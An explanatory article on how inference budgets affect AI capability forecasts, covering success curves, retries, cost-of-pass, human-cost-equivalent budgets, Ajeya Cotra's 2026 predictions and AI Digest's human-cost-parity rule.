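# Inference budgets in forecasts of what AI can do

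## What an inference budget is and why a forecast needs one

An inference budget is the most computation or money that an AI system may use on a task. After developers train a model, it does further computation each time someone gives it a question or a job. This is called inference compute, or test-time compute in some papers. A user can stop a model after a few seconds, at a cost of a fraction of a cent, or let it work for days at a cost of thousands of dollars. With the larger budget, the same model can often do work that it fails to do with the smaller one.

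Forecasts of AI progress often name a task and a date but not how much can be spent on running the system. For example, a forecast might say that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be able to prepare a small company's annual accounts. Two people can agree on what every word of this means and still disagree about whether it came true, because one pictured a system that does the job for less than the price of lunch and the other pictured one that costs as much as a car. Sometimes this difference doesn't matter, because the answer is the same at any budget either of them would accept. In other cases, the answer depends entirely on the budget. Telling these cases apart takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

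### What the money buys

Large language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers charge by the token, often more for output than for input. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, at $15 per million tokens read and $60 per million tokens written. An attempt in which o1 read 200,000 tokens and wrote 50,000 therefore cost $6.

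The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model reason for longer. Many models write out intermediate working before they answer, and this uses tokens like any other text. A larger token budget lets the model try an approach, find that it fails and start over.

A model by itself only turns text into text, so for bigger jobs developers wrap it in a scaffold (or harness). This is software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times. These runs use many tokens because the model usually re-reads the record of its work at every call. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the final record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 5 million tokens in total. A limit of 100,000 tokens can therefore be workable or far too low, depending on whether it counts what the model reads.

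*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts all input, output and reasoning tokens. It allows between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run on its five main benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and up to 100 million on a simulated cyberattack. When the record of a run on the main benchmarks passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary that the model writes, so the run can continue beyond the amount of text the model can take in at once.

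A system can also try a task more than once. It can submit an answer, revise it and resubmit within one run, or it can start several fresh runs that share nothing. With a fixed total budget, more runs mean shorter runs, which can raise or lower the score. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same models either one run with the whole budget or ten runs with a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, with 5 million tokens in total, the average across six models was 41.7% with one run and 60.6% with ten. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the average was 62.5% with one run and 65.3% with ten, and the ten runs pulled ahead only when the total was close to 10 million tokens. Three of the newer models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one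 long one. The comparison included only twelve FrontierMath problems, so the small differences there deserve little weight, but the nineteen-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to dismiss.

### The success curve and the required budget

The success curve S(b) is the probability that a system completes a task when it may spend b. Each curve applies to one system, one task and one procedure, which covers the scaffold, the permitted attempts and how the result is checked. McFadyen and colleagues estimate such curves by recording the token count at which each run first reaches its credited score. If five runs at a task include one that succeeds after 1 million tokens, one after 2 million, one after 6 million and two that never succeed, the estimated curve is zero below 1 million tokens, then rises to 20% at 1 million, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 6 million, where it stays.

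Their published curves average over all the tasks in a benchmark, whereas a forecast usually concerns one task or one narrow kind of task. Some curves cover a single task. *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) describes how OpenAI, after verifying the proof, measured how often its models solved that problem at different amounts of compute.

A forecast also demands some success rate, whether or not it states one. "Able to do the accounts" might mean half the time or 99 times in 100. Call the demanded rate q. The required budget, b*, is then:

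b* = the smallest b for which S(b) ≥ q

If the curve levels off below q, no amount of money is enough and b* is infinite. *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a survey by Tom Cunningham, gives the economist's version of b*, which he calls expenditure at a fixed score. It was published in July 2026 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cunningham contrasts this measure with the usual practice of fixing the expenditure and reporting the score, and with reporting the score at the plateau, where further spending adds almost nothing. He considers a raw score adequate if the curve is nearly flat at some reasonable level of spending, but not if returns to spending stay high. If the curve never flattens, there is no plateau score to report.

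A forecast with budget B comes true exactly when b* is at most B. This assumes that a larger budget never hurts, which is safe only if the system can stop before it makes a good answer worse. McFadyen and colleagues found that on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, models reached a correct answer and then revised it for the worse. Their curves cannot fall because they use the best submission in a run, but a client who received the last submission would have got worse results.

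The required budget, b*, also falls over time as models improve and prices drop, so a forecast about the end of 2027 concerns b* at that date. Nobody knows that value in advance, so a forecaster has a probability distribution over it.

Now let the readers of a forecast imagine different budgets, from B_low at the stingy end to B_high at the generous end. If b* turns out to be at or below B_low, all of them agree that the forecast came true. If b* lies above B_high, all of them agree that it failed. They disagree only when b* is above B_low and at or below B_high, and the harm that the missing budget does to the forecast is the probability of that event:

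P(B_low < b* ≤ B_high) = P(b* ≤ B_high) − P(b* ≤ B_low)

Suppose a human would charge $2,000 for a job, and readers of a forecast about whether AI can do it assume inference budgets anywhere from $200 to $20,000, a factor of ten either way. Let b* be the smallest budget at which AI can do the job, or infinity if no budget is enough. A forecaster might put 45% on b* being at most $200, 10% on it being between $200 and $20,000, and 45% on it being above $20,000. The forecast is then 45% for a reader who assumes $200 and 55% for one who assumes $20,000. Few decisions depend on that difference, so the wording isn't worth arguing over.

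If the three numbers were instead 20%, 50% and 30%, the forecast for the same job and the same readers would range from 20% to 70%, depending on the budget. A forecaster who meant $200 and wrote "20%" would look badly calibrated to a judge who allows $20,000, because forecasts of this kind would come true 70% of the time. Yet the forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about the question they had in mind.

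The claim that budgets seldom matter is therefore about the middle number. It is plausible for tasks that a system can either do for a few dollars or not do at any price, but much less plausible for tasks where success rises slowly with spending across the range people have in mind.

### Trying again

Repeated attempts can produce exactly such a slow climb. Imagine a system that completes a task on 5% of its tries, at $10 a try, with every try independent of the others. All of n tries fail with probability 0.95ⁿ. For n = 45 that is about 10%, so $450 buys a 90% chance of at least one success. Other demanded rates give other required budgets:

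| Success rate demanded | Tries needed | Required budget | Average spending if the system stops at its first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | $140 | $102 |
| 90% | 45 | $450 | $180 |
| 99% | 90 | $900 | $198 |

The readers imagined budgets from $200 to $20,000. If the forecast requires success half the time, b* is $140 and they all agree that it came true. If it requires 90%, b* is $450 and they disagree. A forecast that doesn't specify reliability can therefore also be ambiguous about its budget, even when the system's abilities are fully known.

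The last column approaches $200, which Erol and colleagues call the cost-of-pass. This is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds, here $10 / 0.05. If tries are independent, the expected number needed to get the first success is one divided by the success rate, or 20. If the success rate is zero, the cost-of-pass is infinite. The cost-of-pass is the average amount someone spends if they keep trying until they succeed. It is useful for comparing models, but it makes a poor spending limit, because a hard cap of $200 pays for 20 tries, which have only a 64% chance of producing at least one success.

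A forecast with budget B also counts wasteful methods, as long as they solve the task within B. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. They found that three or four votes did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six datasets. That is a reason for a company choosing a supplier to skip majority voting, but not a reason to leave it out of the forecast.

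The arithmetic above also assumes that 5% is the success rate on this particular task. A system that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen also averages 5%, but giving it 45 tries at each task would not raise its score. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2B, a small model, write solutions to competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% of them with one try and 7.1% with 10,000 tries each. If its chance had been 0.02% on every problem, 10,000 independent tries would have solved about 86% of them. The shortfall means that repeated tries helped on some problems, but most were practically out of reach. The Pythia family of models solved none of the problems in 10,000 tries.

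Repeated tries complete a task only if something can pick out a good result. The 45 tries in the example yield, on average, two or three good results and more than forty bad ones. Brown and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one try is right, from the ability to identify the right answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, the projects' own tests can check each repair, and an open model went from solving 15.9% of problems with one try to 56% with 250. No such check was available on MATH, a set of mathematics word problems. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 raised coverage there from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share answered correctly by the best selection method they tried rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting returns the most common answer, so it cannot find a right answer that is rare, and using a second model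 to score the answers did little better. Current models would do far better on these problems, but the gap between producing a right answer and identifying it can arise on any task that lacks a reliable check.

Even a good check limits reliability if it sometimes accepts wrong results. Suppose the check in the example accepts every right result and one in fifty wrong ones. Each try then has a 5% chance of producing a right result that passes and a 1.9% chance (a fiftieth of 95%) of producing a wrong one that passes. The first result to pass is therefore right about 72% of the time. More tries make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the 72%. If the forecast requires 90%, no budget is enough, whereas $450 would be enough with a perfect check.

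In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until a solution passed the standard tests, then ran much more thorough tests on the solutions that had passed. Weaker models' solutions failed the thorough tests more often, so some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers added a penalty for each wrong solution that passed the standard tests, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computation was free. Formal mathematics is an exception because proof checkers, which are programs that verify formal proofs line by line, accept only correct proofs. Retrying therefore keeps nearly all of its benefit there.

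If a person checks the results, the budget has to include that person's time. At $100 an hour and fifteen minutes per result, reviewing 45 results costs $1,125, two and a half times the cost of the computation. Erol and colleagues leave verification out of their main figures, though their formula can include it, and they point out that random guessing can exploit this omission. They had a cheap model guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Its cost-of-pass was about two hundredths of a cent, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't guessing. The $8.07 figure assumes that a human expert answers the questions where the expert is cheaper. The guessing model is right about one time in four, but its user can't tell which answers are right without checking them. Cunningham, in the survey for METR, says that expenditure should ideally include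 every cost, even that of experiments a system runs along the way.

### One long run or several short ones

The cheaper way to measure the success curve at $200, $2,000 and $20,000 is to start runs with a $20,000 limit and record which have succeeded by the time they reach each amount. The more expensive way is to start separate runs for each limit and tell the system its limit at the outset.

According to Cunningham's survey for METR, a system's results partway through a long run are comparable to its results under a smaller budget only if what it does at each moment depends on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to come. People clearly don't work this way. An accountant with a week for a job may spend the first day reading files, but with only one day would hand in something rough by evening. Likewise, a system that expects to spend $20,000 may have nothing to show after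 $200, although it could have produced a passable result if $200 had been the limit from the start. The long run then understates success at small budgets and makes b* look higher than it is. Cunningham suggests telling both humans and AI systems their budget and the scoring rule in advance, and adds that nobody is sure how large the effect is in practice.

McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves from long runs. They also compared one run with ten by cutting those same recorded runs at shorter lengths, so the comparison may underestimate what short runs can achieve. A forecast of what AI can do "with $200" is most naturally about a system set up to work within $200, so it needs the figure from separate runs made with that budget.

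METR's survey also warns against confusing a limit of $2,000 on every task with an average of $2,000 across many tasks. An average lets the system save money on easy tasks and spend the savings on hard ones.

### A budget set by human pay

Human work has a success curve as well. Cunningham draws one beside the AI's in every comparison with people, since a person with more paid hours usually does better too. A forecast that an AI will "do what an accountant does" has thus already fixed one budget without mentioning it, namely the accountant's fee. One proposal for the missing number is to allow the AI the same amount. This is the human-cost-equivalent budget:

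human-cost-equivalent budget = hours × hourly wage + expenses

The hours and the wage are those of a competent human who does the same task to the same standard. A job that takes 24 hours at $75 an hour and needs a $200 data licence costs $2,000. Erol and colleagues price their human experts similarly but leave out expenses. They estimate that a GPQA-Diamond question takes about 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. At Indian pay rates, their estimate drops to between $23 and $29.

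The cost ratio is the AI's spending divided by the human cost. The system that needs $450 to reach 90% on a $2,000 job has a ratio of 0.225 (if checking is free), and a forecast that uses the human-cost-equivalent budget allows any ratio up to 1. The forecaster who had 20% at or below $200 and 50% in the disputed range can now give a single number. If half of that 50% lies at or below $2,000, the number is 45% (20% plus 25%).

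## Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 and the human-cost default

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, used the human-cost-equivalent budget in predictions she published on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026. She named two tasks for each of five kinds of work, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by 31 December 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She also forecast METR's time horizon, which has its own budget rules. By March she thought that forecast was too low, as she explained in another post on the blog, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

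In August Cotra revisited all ten tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The table gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Kind of work | Easier task (about 80%) | Verdict | Harder task (about 20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy card game | Not yet |
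| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that she would struggle to tell from festival entries | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that people buy | Probably achieved | Make a much longer or better game, on a par with named favourites of hers | Not yet |
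| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference, from scratch | Ambiguous |

A visual novel is a simple game in which the player reads a story and chooses between branches. In the video and game-design tasks, the AI gets one paragraph of instructions and has to do the rest of the work itself.

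### The footnote on budgets

In a footnote, Cotra grants that a precise prediction would state the most that the AI may spend on its attempt. She argues that the exact figure usually doesn't matter much, because an AI either can't do a task on any realistic budget or can do it very cheaply compared with a human. Where the answer is unclear, she imagines a budget "comparable to the amount you'd have to pay a human".

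Let H be the human cost of a task. Her argument is that the required budget, b*, rarely falls near H. If "near" means within a factor of ten, she is claiming that this probability is small for most tasks:

P(H/10 < b* ≤ 10H)

Cotra writes "generally" and "often", so a few exceptions wouldn't refute her. But "realistic" is open to interpretation, since some people would consider 3H a realistic amount to spend.

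Exceptions are probably more common on a list like hers than among tasks in general. Cotra picked tasks that she thought AI would just manage or just miss by the deadline, and b* for such a task may well be passing through the disputed range at about that time. If b* fell tenfold every year, it would take two years to get from 10H to H/10. If it dropped from infinity to a few cents with the release of a single model, it would skip the range, and the budget would hardly matter whatever the deadline.

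### Four tasks with a price

Testing the claim requires a human cost for each task. The hours and wages below are rough assumptions, and someone else could reasonably double or halve them. The party figure leaves out food and decorations because the family pays for those whoever organises it.

| Task | Assumed human work | Human cost | Tenfold range | Would the budget change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
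| Olympiad problem | 4.5 hours at $100 | $450 | $45 to $4,500 | No |
| Visual novel | 120 hours at $20 | $2,400 | $240 to $24,000 | Probably not |
| Children's party | 8 hours at $30 | $240 | $24 to $2,400 | Probably |
| Four-minute video | 70 hours at $35, plus $550 in expenses | $3,000 | $300 to $30,000 | Possibly |

The Olympiad problem fits Cotra's argument best. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, who get three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions. The $450 is generous to the AI because it covers a whole session for one problem. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, reports the cost of running eight models on the 2026 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 for $3.23. Even $45 would pay for nearly 14 such runs, each covering all six problems.

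Cline made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem, but its prices cover only the single best run. The unreported attempts would have to raise the cost about fourteenfold to cast doubt on a $45 budget. AI models also did the grading. The choice of model mattered more than the amount spent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $17.20 and lost one point, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $5.13 and scored 35. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 12 cents and scored 30, one point more than a gold medal required. But it scored only 3 out of 7 on problem 3 and 2 out of 7 on problem 6, the two problems on which the median human contestant scored zero.

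Either of those two problems could be called the hardest, but a system with full marks has solved both. The UK's six contestants earned 8 of 42 points on problem 3 and 11 on problem 6, while Switzerland's team earned 8 and 3 (IMO, 2026). Problem 6 concerns a sequence in which each number is the smallest one larger than the last that shares a factor with every earlier number. Contestants had to prove that the steps between the numbers repeat in a fixed cycle (Chen, 2026, *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*).

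It is less clear who checked the answers. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their own systems. HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026) gives Xiaohongshu's own account, which is that entrants received the problems after the human contestants had finished, worked to a deadline without human help and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported four more perfect scores, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those. Similarly, a year earlier the IMO's president confirmed Google DeepMind's gold-medal score, while OpenAI, which had not entered, announced its own,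 as The Independent (2025) reported.

Official marking would still assess only the mathematics. Chen (2025), who has worked as a marker, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the organisers draw up a scheme before the exam for how many points each kind of progress earns. None of the conditions that Xiaohongshu described limits spending. Cotra's prediction doesn't require official marking, and she counts it as decisively achieved, which would be hard to dispute given the perfect scores from several systems and several graders.

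The change since 2025 is also what Cotra would expect. That year every AI system failed problem 6, without even finding the right final answer, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*. In 2026 an AI system could do the whole exam for a few dollars. The comparison is loose because the problems were different and nobody outside the companies knows what they spent in 2025. Still, b* seems to have fallen from more than the companies were spending to almost nothing without anyone observing it near $450.

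The visual novel is probably a second case where money makes no difference. Two hours of reading at 200 words a minute is 24,000 words, or perhaps 30,000 with the branches. The 120 hours in the table allow 60 for writing, 40 for pictures and 20 for assembly and testing. A 30,000-word draft is about 40,000 tokens, which would cost $2.40 even at o1's 2024 price of $60 per million. Twenty complete drafts and 500 pictures at an assumed ten cents each would cost about $100, less than half of the smallest budget in the table. Cotra's doubts in August were about human help rather than cost. Online shops sell visual novels that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made, but she suspected that most of the makers gave the AI much more help than one paragraph. She still expected that a good general-purpose scaffold could probably meet her strict criteria.

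For the party, by contrast, Cotra herself considered the budget when scoring her prediction. She wrote that every component seems to be there, but nobody has shown an AI doing the whole job. One possibility she raised is that AI could do it, but only with more work on the scaffold and more spending on inference than anyone wants to put into a child's party. In that case, b* is above what most parents would pay and may be close to H.

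A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Paying a human to organise a party is cheap, but the job involves many short messages. Suppose the agent makes 300 calls to the model over three weeks, each adding 1,000 tokens to the record. If it re-reads the whole record on each call, it reads about 45 million tokens in total, which costs $226 at $5 per million. That is almost exactly the human's pay. If the scaffold summarises the record to keep it below 50,000 tokens, the cost falls to $75 at most. With $24, the agent could read about 16,000 tokens per call, and it might lose track of details such as a guest's nut allergy. A budget of $2,400 would allow several agents to check each other's work.

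Setting up the scaffold also costs money. If it takes a programmer ten hours at $100 an hour, set-up adds $1,000 to the cost of the first party, more than four times the $240 human fee. Spread over 100 parties, it adds $10 to each. Cotra's footnote covers only inference, so it gives no rule for counting set-up costs, and whether AI can organise a party for $240 could depend on how they are counted.

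The budget may or may not affect whether AI can make the video. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a second, a four-minute video made of eight-second clips takes 30 clips and costs $120 if all of them are usable. If each clip has probability p of being usable, and the system can recognise a bad clip and try again, the average cost is $120/p. That is $240 when half the clips are usable, $1,200 when one in ten is, and $6,000 when one in fifty is. A budget equal to the $3,000 human cost is enough on average if p is at least 4%. The budget therefore matters if the system fails because good clips are rare, but much less if it can't keep two characters looking the same across 30 clips or can't detect that they have changed.

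In August, several start-ups seemed to offer just this kind of video, but the best examples Cotra could get were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. She thought the task was on track for the end of the year.

In this small sample, the budget is irrelevant to one task, probably irrelevant to another and potentially decisive for two. Cotra's "generally" may still hold over a longer list, and three of the harder tasks (the wedding, the festival film and the ambitious game) looked out of reach in August for reasons other than money. But even one exception can matter a lot when someone scores a short list. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so an 80% forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If AI had managed the other four easier tasks, a disagreement over a few hundred dollars in the party's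 budget would determine whether Cotra's average penalty on the five was 0.04 (if the party succeeded) or 0.16 (if it didn't).

### Tasks without an obvious wage

The human-cost default gives no budget for playing Pokémon, because nobody pays ten-year-olds to do it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Cotra thought 50 hours was not far from what a child would take. She then compared computation instead of money. She estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Over 50 hours the brain would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, as many as the model uses for 450 million tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost $2,250. If a child's time were worth $10 an hour, the human-cost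 budget would be $500, so the budget based on computation would be 4.5 times as large.

The Slay the Spire 2 prediction needs a limit on practice. In January Cotra allowed the AI some time to learn the game, as a human would have. Her August version compares the AI with a top player who has 50 hours of play, and gives the AI a comparable amount of practice. She cites a project whose agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty level and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even though they used software built for the game, which her rules exclude. She thinks more practice would probably have helped, but not enough to match a top human.

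For the mathematics paper, published prices leave out the most important cost, that of failed attempts. OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had solved ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, at less than $2,000 each in tokens. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Cotra's task lets the AI choose its own problem, so the budget should include failed searches. If one search in ten succeeds, a publishable result costs up to $20,000, the same as a mathematician who spends 400 hours on a paper at $50 an hour. However, Cotra called this prediction ambiguous because several people told her that AI agents couldn't yet explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves, not because of the cost.

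### Vague quality matters more than vague budgets

The same is true of most of the creative tasks. Cotra asks for a "decent" visual novel, a "somewhat-coherent" plot and a film that she, "not a film buff", would find hard to tell from a festival entry. One of the AI models she consulted in August first answered that the four-minute video had been done, then changed its answer because she asked for specific examples, not because of the budget. The dispute over the mathematics paper is also about quality, since it depends on whether a correct proof with a poor explanation counts.

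A judge also has to settle the quality standard before the budget, because the human cost depends on it. Two students with a phone might make a four-minute film in a weekend. At 16 hours each and $15 an hour, that is $480. A small professional crew might charge $20,000 for a film of the same length. Until the judge decides which film the AI has to match, the human-cost-equivalent budget could be off by a factor of about forty. Setting the budget first causes a milder problem, because the question of how good the film must be would still make sense with a budget of either $480 or $20,000.

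The party is the main exception. Cotra lists what the organiser has to do (find a date, send invitations, track replies, order suitable food and so on), and parents would mostly agree on whether someone had done it. It is still unclear how much the AI may spend, how much help it gets with the set-up, and how often it has to succeed.

### Judging attempts that nobody has paid for

Cotra expected that some of her predictions would be hard to test directly because the budgets are high. For those, she planned to rely on "the best judgment of my friends" who understand current AI. A prediction can need this kind of judgment even when the question is well defined. For example, there is an answer to whether an AI can organise a wedding on a $6,000 inference budget (150 hours of a planner's time at $40 an hour), even if nobody ever tries it.

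If a system succeeds reliably for $3, it can also succeed on any larger budget, but if it fails for $3, we still don't know what it would do for $6,000. A friendly panel is therefore often needed to declare that AI can't do something, but seldom to declare that it can. Cotra expected most of her harder tasks to end with the verdict that AI can't do them.

A single attempt wouldn't be enough either, because one success shows only that the success rate is above zero. Suppose the prediction requires success 80% of the time and the AI organises ten parties, eight of them well. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Those ten parties would cost $2,400 at the human rate, which a foundation could easily afford. Ten weddings would cost $60,000, and ten couples would have to accept the risk that the AI would organise theirs badly.

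Without such tests, judges look at what people already use AI for. Cotra is confident about the wedding because the commercial incentive is obvious and she would have heard of the first one that an AI planned from start to finish. This is good evidence about budgets below the human cost, where an AI planner would have customers, but weak evidence about larger budgets, since almost nobody would pay an AI five times a planner's fee. The human-cost default suits this kind of evidence because it covers the budgets at which a working system would probably attract attention. The evidence is weaker for the party, because few parents pay an organiser.

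Cotra delegated much of the August scoring to two AI models, Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. For the party prediction, Fable rated it likely that an AI had already organised a party without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated this unlikely. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but marked the prediction unclear. Because of a payment problem, Sol ran on its fastest setting for part of the conversation, so it had a small inference budget for some of the judging.

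Counting only documented attempts would avoid relying on anyone's opinion. The party would then have been a clear "no" in August. But this changes the question from what AI can do to what somebody has paid for and published, and an AI could be capable of something for months before anyone demonstrated it. Asking a panel keeps the original question but makes the forecast partly a prediction of what the panel will think. Cotra's choice is reasonable for a personal forecast, but for a bet between strangers it would be better to pay for the ten parties.

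There is no such test for the most ambitious system she defines. A top-human-expert-dominating AI achieves ambitious long-term goals in any domain better than the world's leading expert, "using a comparable amount of time and cost". She gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2026. The budget is part of the definition, so a system that beats the best physicist only by spending a thousand times as much doesn't qualify. The budget also depends on what the expert earns. If a physicist earns $200,000 a year and a chief executive earns $20 million, the budget for the executive's work is a hundred times larger, although that work may need no more computation. People easily leave out the limit when they use the term in passing. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi describes the same kind of system, which he calls TED-AI, simply as one that can do all digital tasks.

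Cotra gives nearly full automation of AI research a 10% chance but doesn't state a budget. Her prediction comes true if progress would slow by less than 25% were the leading AI company to dismiss all its technical staff. She pictures thousands of AI agents running experiments on hundreds of chips, but doesn't specify whether the company may also spend the salaries it saves. If it had 1,000 staff at $1 million a year each, the human-cost default would let it spend an extra $1 billion a year on computation for their replacements.

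## AI Digest's rule that AI may cost no more than human wages

Cotra can settle her own predictions by consulting friends, but a contest with hundreds of entrants needs a written rule about spending. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to a general audience, has such a rule for its yearly forecasting survey. It runs the survey with the AI Futures Project, whose staff co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress. The 2025 survey had 421 entrants, and Cotra came third, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The deadline for the 2026 survey was 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

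One of the 2026 questions asks for the year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on 37 benchmarks into a single number. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a matching market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, reproduces the survey's rule, which the survey calls human cost parity. An AI system may spend no more on compute than a human would be paid to do the same task equally well. Other expenses count on both sides. If an engineer earns $800 for a machine-learning job and rents $200 of computing time for experiments, the limit is $1,000. An AI that uses $900 of tokens and the same $200 of computing time exceeds the limit, because its total is $1,100.

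The AI also must not have a systematic unfair advantage over the humans in the comparison, such as internet access that they lacked. The rule's main example is pass@k, in which a model produces k answers and an automatic grader picks the best. Retrying helps most when something can identify a good result, and in pass@k the grader does this for the model. The survey bars pass@k wherever it would be an unfair advantage, even if all k answers together cost less than a human.

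### From ten questions to one allowance

A benchmark may contain some questions that take a human minutes and others that take weeks. To estimate the human cost of a score, the organisers therefore rank the questions by how much a human would cost to work on each one. If the AI solved N% of the questions, they add up the costs of the cheapest N%. For each question the AI didn't solve, they then add the cost of the most expensive question in that cheapest N%.

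Suppose that ten questions would cost $50, $50, $100, $100, $200, $300, $500, $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 in human wages. If an AI solves six, the rule compares its cost with $2,000, which is $800 for the cheapest six questions plus $300 for each of the other four.

| Questions solved | Cost of that many cheapest questions | Charge for unsolved questions | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500 | 5 × $200 = $1,000 | $1,500 |
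| 6 | $800 | 4 × $300 = $1,200 | $2,000 |
| 7 | $1,300 | 3 × $500 = $1,500 | $2,800 |
| 8 | $2,300 | 2 × $1,000 = $2,000 | $4,300 |
| 9 | $5,300 | 1 × $3,000 = $3,000 | $8,300 |
| 10 | $15,300 | none | $15,300 |

The charge for unsolved questions makes sense if you imagine a person who gives up on any question after spending $300 on it. They solve the six cheapest questions for $800 and waste $300 on each of the other four, because nobody can tell in advance which questions will be too hard. The total is again $2,000. It would be the same if the last question cost $10 million to solve, so a few nearly impossible questions don't inflate the allowance.

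The allowance does rise with the AI's own score, however. If the questions cost c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, from cheapest to most expensive, then going from k solved questions to k + 1 raises the allowance by:

(n − k) × (cₖ₊₁ − cₖ)

Going from six questions to seven adds 4 × $200, or $800, to the spending limit, so a system can fail the test on a medium budget and pass it on a larger one. If it solves five questions for $1,400, six for $2,500 and seven for $2,700, its scores of five and seven count but its score of six doesn't. A forecaster can't look up a single budget in advance, because the budget depends on the score being forecast.

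The total can also depend heavily on one estimate. If the question estimated at $300 actually costs humans $600, the six cheapest questions cost $1,000, the most expensive of them costs $500, and the allowance for six solved questions rises from $2,000 to $3,000. The allowance doesn't depend on which six questions the AI solved, so solving the $10,000 question instead of a $50 one doesn't increase it.

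The survey says these steps hold humans and AI to a fixed budget per problem, but they only produce a total. An AI could spend $1,910 on one question and $10 on each of the other nine without exceeding $2,000. A limit of $300 per question would rule this out.

### How the organisers applied the rule in 2025

The 2025 edition had almost the same rule. Its wording mentioned only wages, but in practice the organisers already counted some other expenses. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) included chip rental in the human cost of RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. It put the median human expert's score after eight hours at 0.66, for about $1,500, on a scale where 1 is the score of an expert's reference solution. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.61 for about $1,300, so its score counted.

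Claude reached that score by making 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and keeping the best. The survey allowed this on RE-Bench because the human experts could also check their scores as they worked. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.39 at a cost of $1,500, which would probably fail the test. The median expert scored 0.05 in two hours, so a straight line between the two human results puts 0.39 at about 5.3 hours and about $1,000 in wages. For a score of 0.66, $1,500 would be within the limit, because the rule compares the AI's cost with the cost of human work "to the same level".

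On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, the organisers rejected a score of 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 model because it was the best of five attempts, and working engineers normally don't have the hidden tests used to pick the best one. They did not reject the score over cost, and o3 might well have met the cost limit.

The cost limit mattered for FrontierMath because o3's score depended on how much compute it used. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% with a lot of compute and about 8% with much less, when the previous best was 2%. OpenAI didn't say what either run cost. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the trader Eric Neyman asked how the question would resolve if it closed immediately, and guessed between 5% and 10%.

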